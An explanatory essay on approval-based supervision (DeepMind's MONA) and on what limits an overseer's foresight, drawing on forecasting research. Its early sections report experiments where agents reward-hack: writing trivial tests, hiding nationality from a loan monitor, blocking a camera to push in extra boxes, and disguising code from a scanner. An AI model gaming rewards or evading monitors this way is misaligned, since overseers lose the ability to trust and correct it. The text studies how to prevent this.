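# Whether AI-assisted overseers can extend the horizon of approval-based supervision

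## How approval-based supervision works and why it depends on foresight

Approval-based supervision trains an AI agent by having an overseer reward each action for how useful they expect it to be. The overseer, a person who may use tools, gives the reward without waiting to see what the action leads to. In outcome-based training, the more familiar method, the agent finishes the whole task, and the result determines the reward for every action that led to it.

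AI safety researchers took up approval-based supervision because an agent that learns from results can find ways to get good results that its designers would have rejected had they understood them. Judging actions in advance prevents many of these methods, but it also means that what the agent can learn to do is limited by how well the overseer can predict the consequences of its actions.

### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

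Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and receiving numerical scores. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the main parts. A policy is a mapping from states to actions. A reward signal defines the agent's goal by scoring its performance from moment to moment. A value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards. An action can bring a low immediate reward but lead to a state with a high value, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate. Standard reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, because the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest sum of expected rewards, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

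Many of today's agents are large language models that browse the web, use software tools or write and debug code. These tasks can take many actions, and a single result at the end gives little information about which actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, treats it as the central bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and reports that it worsens as the sequences of actions grow more complex. Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that a single reward at the end of a task becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer.

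Developers can respond by also scoring individual steps. A step is the unit of action that the overseer judges at one time, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Scoring steps is not enough for approval-based supervision as the field now practises it, because training may still credit earlier actions for later rewards.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Approval-based supervision goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, whether or not they are. Christiano accepted that the weaker of the two, agent or overseer, would limit how good the decisions could be. As a remedy,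 he proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and then strengthening both together.

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a tested training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) appeared in that year's proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In a blog post about the paper, also cited here as *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit Christiano's proposals for the notion of approval. In the discussion below the post, Shah distinguishes two choices that people often conflate: whether feedback concerns the process or the outcome, and whether training propagates rewards backwards in time. The paper's main experiments vary only the second.

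MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour its designer does not want. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe because users rate such answers well. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return only through two or more steps together, as when it sets itself an easy exam and then passes it.

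Multi-step reward hacks are usually harder to catch than single-step ones. Early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before, where nobody knows how far to trust the reward.

### The two objectives

At each step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \,\right]$$

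Here $r_i$ is the reward for the action the policy chooses at step $i$, $r_{i+1}$ is the reward at the next step, and so on up to the last step, $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the rest of the task might go, and $\max$ means that the goal of training is to find the policy that makes the whole expression largest.

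MONA replaces this with

$$\max_{\pi}\ \left(\, r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i \,\right)$$

The immediate reward $r^{I}_i$ scores the action at step $i$ alone. The approval reward $r^{A}_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much that action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps are left out, which has the same effect as setting $\gamma$ to zero in the ordinary formula. The optimization horizon, the number of steps over which later rewards can influence earlier actions, is therefore one. In practice the change is small. The DeepMind team cut each recorded run of the agent into one-step episodes, added the approval reward where the environment did not already include it, and then applied a standard learning algorithm.

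Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then the program itself. The overseer gives 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.6 for easy ones, and the program later earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests, because they lead to a total of 1.6 rather than 1.2. MONA compares only the overseer's scores for the tests, so it favours thorough ones. If the overseer could not tell the two sets of tests apart, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would still favour the easy tests.

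Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can come to act with the future in mind, "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from optimization, which finds whatever sequence of actions earns high reward, whether or not a human can follow it. MONA removes foresight-via-optimization, so the agent's foresight comes only from the reward, which a human bases on their own expectations about where each action will lead. The agent may still act on long plans, but it learns them one approved step at a time.

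### Which incentives disappear and which remain

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the safety argument with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from a decision to the things it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a path leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval reward for the present step count. The present action can still affect later states and rewards, but those rewards don't count in the objective for that action.

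An action that only prepares for a later hack therefore gets no reward for the preparation, even if the overseer doesn't notice the hack. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to make money using a computer and happens to try sending malicious emails, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Training on profit could teach the agent to disguise the code, but MONA would not, because the overseer would see disguised code as no more useful than undisguised code, even if the overseer had never thought about disguises.

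The approval reward can still be hacked, because an agent gains if it convinces the overseer, at the moment of judging, that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its actions helps an honest overseer judge them but also gives the agent more ways to mislead. MONA does not address this kind of single-step hacking, as its inventors acknowledge. They assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that single-step hacks do less damage than multi-step ones. Both assumptions seem reasonable for small steps, but neither is proven, and both weaken as steps get larger. The team therefore advises designers to make no step larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

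Removing the incentive for a behaviour also does not rule it out. Each action that sets up a hack might happen to be the one that looks best to the overseer. A model might also have acquired goals from another part of its training and pursue them over many steps, even though the reward does not encourage this.

### Results in three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to provoke multi-step hacking. In the main experiments both methods received the same rewards, so any difference came from whether training credited earlier steps for later rewards.

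In the first setting, which resembles the made-up case above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code. A second, fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward based on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the team told the agent to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests that the agents never saw. One ordinarily trained agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged.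 MONA agents also tried writing easy tests during training, but training did not reinforce it.

In the second setting, the same kind of model handled invented loan applications. It first summarized an application, while a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each right answer scored +1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Across five seeds, ordinary training pushed the agent above that ceiling while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize, because the summaries conveyed information about nationality in a form it missed. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the stated nationality in each application,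 which sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score. The same change did not affect the MONA agent, which scored close to 0.4.

The third setting is a small gridworld in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, and the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. In their main analysis, Farquhar and colleagues computed policies exactly by value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the task, and found that MONA avoided the hack while longer optimization horizons led to it. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten trials of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5%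 of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. In a further test, training with MONA removed the behaviour from a network that had always hacked, so MONA does more than steer the agent away from discovering the hack.

These experiments support the incentive argument well but provide much less evidence about foresight over long periods. Both language-model tasks lasted two steps, so the overseer never had to look more than one step ahead. The gridworld allowed up to 50 steps, but the team calculated the approval reward from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, which gave the PPO agent an overseer with perfect foresight. The team also hand-picked settings that would show the effect. In an auction game reported only in an appendix, ordinary training led to the same behaviour as MONA, and there was no hack to prevent.

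### Where the foresight comes from

Two results in the paper's appendix show how MONA's performance depends on the approval reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval reward equals the true value of the next state for an agent that will act perfectly from then on, because the best choice for one step is then also the best choice for the whole task. If the reward instead equals the next state's value if a human expert were to take over, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the action after which the expert would do best. With no approval reward, the gridworld agent could not solve the task unless the team lengthened its optimization horizon.

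Real overseers fall somewhere between these cases, and some good actions will look bad to them. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

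An overseer may work hard on a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues would allow thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences of one action. What the overseer must avoid is scoring the action by what it actually caused, since later rewards would then reach earlier actions by way of the approval. Between pure prediction and pure hindsight lie several intermediate designs, and Farquhar and colleagues list six in roughly decreasing order of safety:

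1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves the action if it would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer delegates either of these predictions to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and bases approval on the reward they reach.
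5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the consequences there.
6. The overseer lets the whole task play out in reality and computes approval from the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The language-model experiments used the overseer's own prediction of how useful an action would be, which the team expects to be the right choice in many cases. Delegated prediction and simulation could let the overseer account for longer-term consequences, but the order of the list implies that they are somewhat less safe.

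How far ahead an overseer must see depends on the task. It takes minutes to find out whether tests for a short program are good, but it may take years to find out whether a research plan or an investment is. An overseer's foresight horizon is the longest delay between an action and its effects at which the overseer still ranks actions usefully better than a simple baseline would. Under MONA, all deliberate guidance beyond the present step has to come from the overseer's foresight within that horizon. The question is whether AI tools can lengthen it.

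## What sets the foresight horizon: skill, information and intrinsic unpredictability

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Someone who knows today's weather can predict tomorrow's much better than someone who knows only the seasonal average, but has almost no advantage in predicting the weather two months away. An overseer's ability to judge actions declines similarly. Whether AI tools can slow this decline depends on its cause, which may be poor reasoning, missing information, or unpredictability that nobody can remove.

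### Defining the horizon

*The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for stating how far ahead a forecast works: observations to check it against, a rule for scoring it, and a tolerance for error. The tolerance is often based on a baseline, such as the long-term average.

Let $h$ be the lead time, the time between making a forecast and learning the answer. Let $L(h)$ be the overseer's average loss at that lead time and $L_0(h)$ the baseline's, with lower losses better. The overseer's advantage and foresight horizon are then

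$$A(h) = L_0(h) - L(h), \qquad T = \max\{\,h : A(h) > \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest advantage that is of any use. (Here $T$ is the horizon, not the last step of a task.) For an overseer who ranks actions, the loss could be the share of pairs of actions that they put in the wrong order. The baseline could be a coin toss, which gets half the pairs wrong, or a rule of thumb such as always choosing the cheaper action.

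An overseer's horizon therefore changes with the question, and a stronger baseline or a stricter tolerance shortens it. Wesselkamp and colleagues use a simulation of tree growth in Freiburg's city forest, from a stand age of 45 years to 110, to show how much the tolerance can matter. When they allowed an error of one yield class, a grade foresters use for a stand's productivity, the average forecast for Douglas fir failed at the start. With an allowance of two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species would have lasted all 65 years.

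The advantage need not shrink steadily with lead time either. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, where past data help at lead times of one to four months and again at eleven to thirteen, but not in between. A forecaster who stopped at the first failure, at five months, would miss the later window. Shorter lead times can also be unusable even when a longer one is usable.

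### Splitting the loss

Better reasoning could remove only part of a forecaster's loss. Logarithmic scoring separates this part exactly from the rest. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, the loss is 0.22 for a forecaster who gave it an 80% probability and 3.0 for one who gave it 5%.

Suppose the forecaster holds information $\mathcal{I}$ and announces probabilities $q$ for an outcome $Y$. Let $p^{*}$ be the true probabilities given that information. Catt sets out the standard result that the expected loss is

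$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y)] = H(Y \mid \mathcal{I}) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who draws every correct conclusion from $\mathcal{I}$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecaster reasons perfectly.

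A baseline that ignores $\mathcal{I}$ and always announces the long-run frequencies has an expected loss of $H(Y)$. The forecaster's advantage is therefore

$$A = \left[H(Y) - H(Y \mid \mathcal{I})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the mutual information between the outcome and what the forecaster knows. At any lead time where it is at most $\varepsilon$, even a perfect reasoner with that information has no useful advantage, so a more powerful model would not help.

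Suppose that half of all research projects of a certain kind succeed, and that a pilot study points to the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. The baseline loss is 0.693. An overseer who treats the pilot as 80% reliable reduces the expected loss to 0.500, an advantage of 0.193. An overconfident overseer who treats it as 95% reliable has an expected loss of 0.640, an advantage of only 0.053. Better reasoning could recover the difference, but it could not bring the loss below 0.500. A pilot that was right 90% of the time would lower that floor to 0.325. If a useful advantage has to be at least 0.1, this question is within the first overseer's horizon but beyond the overconfident one's, although both have the same evidence.

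### Skill, information and intrinsic limits

The conditional entropy, which statisticians often call irreducible, is irreducible only for someone who learns nothing more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues more generally that a change of context can make irreducible uncertainty reducible, and vice versa.

Hundreds of researchers tried to predict American teenagers' grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of survey data gathered between birth and age nine. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entry scored 0.19. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he attended his online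 school from the basement, where he often played video games. Bella began to struggle after her father died. The survey had missed an important social network in Lola's life.

Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error, because a better algorithm could not have removed them in the task as its organisers had set it. They are different problems for an overseer, because someone could have asked about Lola's friends when she was nine, but probably nobody could have known then where Charles would sit six years later.

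The conditional entropy therefore needs dividing again. Let $\mathcal{I}^{*}$ be everything that anyone could find out before the overseer has to judge, including what the overseer already knows. The expected loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q)\right]}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid \mathcal{I}) - H(Y \mid \mathcal{I}^{*})}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid \mathcal{I}^{*})}_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

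A limit on foresight is a skill limit if better reasoning from the same information would remove it, and an information limit if facts that somebody could obtain would remove it. An intrinsic limit would remain even with better reasoning and all the obtainable facts.

More data will not always extend a foresight horizon limited by information, because the data may be of the wrong kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a hidden fact with two equally likely values, on which the available data have no bearing. Collecting more of the same data would never reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, but a single observation made under different conditions would reveal the value. An overseer in this position would need an experiment rather than more reports.

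It is also hard to know when only intrinsic unpredictability is left. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can measure the ceiling on accuracy, since nobody knows what data people will be able to collect or how good their methods will become. They advise discussing predictability only tentatively, and always with reference to current data and technology. This seems right for human lives and for most of what an overseer has to judge, though the laws of physics do set a ceiling in some physical systems.

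### What each kind of tool can change

An AI forecaster that reasons about the evidence it is given can reduce only the skill part of the loss. A research agent, which searches for documents or runs tests, reduces the information part. A simulator works out what follows from known facts and rules, so it mainly makes up for a lack of skill. It adds information only if its makers built it from data the overseer doesn't have. None of these tools can reduce the part caused by intrinsic unpredictability.

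For questions about public events, missing information seems to matter more than poor reasoning. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a language model scored 0.116 without a search tool and 0.085 with one. Giving the model prediction-market prices instead of a search tool brought the score to 0.103, about 42% of the improvement from search, since prices already reflect much of what traders know. *Hindcast* (2026) tested nine models with and without access to an archive, and eight of them had better Brier scores with it. The largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. Letting the models search further back in the same archive brought little further benefit.

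An experiment that held the information fixed provides better evidence. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four web search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions, and later gave these saved results to four language models. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. All the models did worse than the market. In the cases where the models trailed it most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models missed as to information they misread. The questions all closed within 14 days, so the finding may not hold for distant events.

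It does not hold for every kind of judgement either. The experts who thought AlphaGo's famous move was a blunder could see the whole board, and Go involves no chance. They lacked only skill, so a research agent could not have helped them by gathering facts about the position. An overseer checking a step in a proof, or a change to a short program, is also limited mainly by skill.

### When small errors grow

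In many physical systems the forecaster knows the rules and can follow them, but small errors in the starting point grow. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, review the theory. In a chaotic system a small initial error $e_0$ grows on average exponentially, at a rate $\lambda$ called the Lyapunov exponent, so that after a time $t$ it is

$$e(t) = e_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, $E$. Setting $e(T) = E$ and solving for $T$ gives the horizon:

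$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{E}{e_0}$$

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it very little. Halving the initial error adds $\ln 2 / \lambda$, however long the horizon already is. If the error starts at a hundredth of the tolerable size, doubling the horizon requires starting at a ten-thousandth, and tripling it requires starting at a millionth.

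Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works this out for an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius $R$ = 2 cm, separated by gaps of $L$ = 5 cm. Two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart hit a disc at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by an angle of at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least $2d/R$ and are at least $2Ld/R$ apart when they reach the next disc. The error therefore grows at least fivefold in one bounce, which makes $\lambda$ equal to $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce.

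A player who could place the ball to within a micrometre could predict about 6.2 bounces before the error matched the radius of a disc. Improving the precision 10,000-fold, to the width of an atom, would add $\ln 10{,}000 / \ln 5$, or about 5.7 bounces. After 12 bounces, an atom-wide error grows to 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc may miss it. The player cannot do much better even in principle, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position would make the ball's velocity less certain. This limit of about 12 bounces is intrinsic and applies to any intelligence with any simulator.

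The formula assumes that errors have a constant growth rate. In the atmosphere, which has motions of every size from gusts to continental weather systems, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the second half a day, and so on, all possible improvements together would add only two days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and the traditional view is that it limits forecasts of particular weather to about two weeks.

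### When a better model multiplies the horizon

The growth rate $\lambda$ is outside the logarithm, so halving it doubles the horizon. A forecaster may find a method whose errors grow more slowly, for example by tracking a slow-moving regularity and ignoring fast details, even though the world remains just as chaotic. Where this is possible, the old horizon was set by the forecaster's skill.

AI weather models seem to work partly in this way. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained some neural networks on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, and others on the full data. In the networks trained on coarse data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.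 The networks trained on the full data reproduced the true rate of growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of the fast details without taking on their errors.

They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model with versions that use different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is weaker evidence because the hourly version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up.

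Very long horizons are possible when the starting point is known almost perfectly. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) reports that large, general-purpose models forecast some chaotic systems accurately for up to two dozen Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$). By the formula above, forecasting that far requires an initial error about 26 billion times smaller than the tolerable one, and few overseers will ever have data that accurate.

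Even the two-week limit on weather forecasts may be partly a limit of information. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched in hindsight for the starting conditions from which the AI model GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 forecasts that they optimised over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The result casts doubt on the two-week limit, but forecasters can't use it to predict further ahead because nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions without already knowing the outcome.

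A model with slow error growth can also make the future look more predictable than it is. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four AI weather models 50 times each from the same date and compared them with a physics-based system. In one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, the runs began with very small differences at scales of around 400 km, which should have grown rapidly but did not. In the other three, the initial differences were already about as large as they could get at that scale, so these runs reveal little about early growth there. The test covered a single starting date, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same lack of early growth in other AI models. An overseer who ran such a simulator several times could easily be too confident if the runs agreed.

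### Ranking actions without predicting outcomes

To decide which of two actions, $a$ and $b$, to approve, an overseer needs only the difference in expected value, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid b]$, where $V$ is how well things turn out. A doctor who knows that one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 40% can rank the treatments correctly without knowing whether the next patient will recover. Lundberg and colleagues similarly describe prediction as estimating the average outcome for everyone who shares the same recorded facts. Individual outcomes may vary widely around that average without making the estimate wrong. Good pinball players cannot predict a long run of bounces either, but Heninger observes that they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and bring it back, which works better on average than leaving it among the discs. An overseer's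 horizon for ranking actions can therefore be much longer than their horizon for predicting outcomes. It ends when they can no longer tell which action has the better average outcome, either because they know too little or because the choice no longer affects the average.

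## Do better forecasters see further ahead?

Some people forecast much more accurately than others, and comparing them at different lead times helps to show what limits the foresight horizon. If the limit is a lack of skill, good forecasters should stay more accurate than ordinary ones as the lead time grows, but if it is intrinsic unpredictability, the two groups' accuracy should converge, because beyond some point nobody can know anything useful.

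The formula for logarithmic loss makes this more precise. Suppose two forecasters have the same information and announce probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. The uncertainty that their information leaves is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their expected losses at lead time $h$:

$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q_1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q_2)\right]$$

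Only the difference between their reasoning errors remains.

One forecaster can outscore another without any foresight. If a kind of event happens half the time and nobody can predict it, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one who says 90% or 10% on a hunch averages 0.41. The first forecaster scores much better but can't tell which events will happen, so the comparison also needs a baseline.

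Good forecasters may also have more information, because they read more and update more often. Whether their advantage comes from reasoning or information matters little to an overseer whose AI tools might supply either. Convergence between the two groups is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing more was knowable or that both groups lacked the same skill, as the Go experts did when they took AlphaGo's move for a blunder.

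### Superforecasters a year ahead

The Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. It called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". In an unpublished report to IARPA, the project plotted the accuracy of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters against the time left before each question closed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, later reproduced the graph in a review of long-range forecasting.

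The graph measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Immediately before closing, both groups were almost always right.

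AUC is useful here because it depends only on how a forecaster ranks events, and an overseer has to rank actions. It also makes overconfidence an unlikely explanation for the gap, since exaggerating every forecast by the same rule would not change their order. Ordinary forecasters beat chance on these questions up to about a year ahead, and superforecasters did so further ahead, so the ordinary forecasters' limit was not intrinsic to the questions.

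The graph cannot show how much further ahead superforecasters could see. Most of the project's forecasts had lead times of one to six months, so the longest lead times on the graph probably represent a minority of the questions. Open Philanthropy thinks the results are compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer lead times, but accepts that nobody can tell from these data whether that is the case.

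The graph also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of effort. *Not So Fast*, a 2026 article by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, describes discussion and updating as essential to how superforecasters work. It cites the project's finding that teams consistently outperformed individuals. An overseer who wants a superforecaster's horizon may therefore need the discussion and updating as well as the reasoning.

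### Specialists and generalists over 25 years

Good evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead is scarce. When Open Philanthropy looked for old forecasts to check, it found that many were too vague to score, gave no probabilities or had no baseline for comparison. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

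The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected precise long-range probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how they turned out. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, participants estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would test a weapon and declare itself a nuclear state within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the probabilities of 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods.

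The researchers counted participants as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic, and the others as generalists. This gave 15 specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. The table gives the average Brier scores. Its baseline is the score for always forecasting the rate at which such events turned out to happen in the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

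| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, the specialists' advantage over the generalists did not shrink at longer horizons. It was 0.01 at five years and 0.03 at both ten and 25. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any horizon, although both groups did somewhat better than the baseline.

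Error also grew about 2.5 times as quickly on borders as on proliferation. This fits Tetlock and colleagues' prediction that accuracy would fall more slowly for people who start with an advantage. More frequent events do not fully explain the difference, because between five and 25 years the baseline's score worsened by 0.08 on both topics, while the specialists' scores worsened by 0.03 on proliferation and 0.09 on borders. Still, this comparison covers only two topics.

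Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. If so, the border specialists may have failed to beat the generalists because they lacked a theory that someone could still develop, and their failure does not show that border changes are intrinsically unpredictable.

The proliferation result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and anyone who worried about those three would have forecast well. In 1997 one participant named South Asia and North Korea as the places where sanctions would not work. Tetlock and colleagues think a short checklist might reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether reassurance or outside pressure could change its mind. So the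 specialists' advantage was partly the kind of information an AI research agent could look up.

The specialists' lead held when the researchers looked only at the three countries that went nuclear, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear before 2022. The specialists also led on a separate question, whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. In 1997 they put the chance at 5%, compared with 13% for generalists, so they would have scored worse than the generalists if it had happened. Over longer periods the two groups gave almost the same averages, about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, so the specialists' knowledge made almost no difference to their average forecasts that far ahead.

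### Reasoning errors that grow with lead time

Some mistakes in Tetlock's data had nothing to do with the state of the world. If an event has probability $f$ in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in $n$ periods is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A risk of 20% over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who began with a forecast of 10% or more raised it by too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. An overseer who makes this mistake will underestimate slow risks, and more so the further ahead they look, but a few lines of arithmetic would correct it. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which may not be true of real risks.

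Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy most at 25 years. A more elaborate method of combining forecasts, which tries to detect what each person knows, worked best at five and ten years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues take this to mean that people disagreed at long range mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. An AI-assisted overseer could easily produce and average many forecasts, but copies of one model may share the same errors, which averaging would not remove.

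Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves beyond 25 years. In the projection, proliferation specialists still easily beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years, while on borders everyone falls to that level soon after 50 years. Comparing forecasters with a constant 50% makes their horizons look longer than they are, because that forecast is very easy to beat when events are rare. On proliferation over 25 years, it would have scored 0.25, much worse than the base rate's 0.10.

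### How the questions shape the curve

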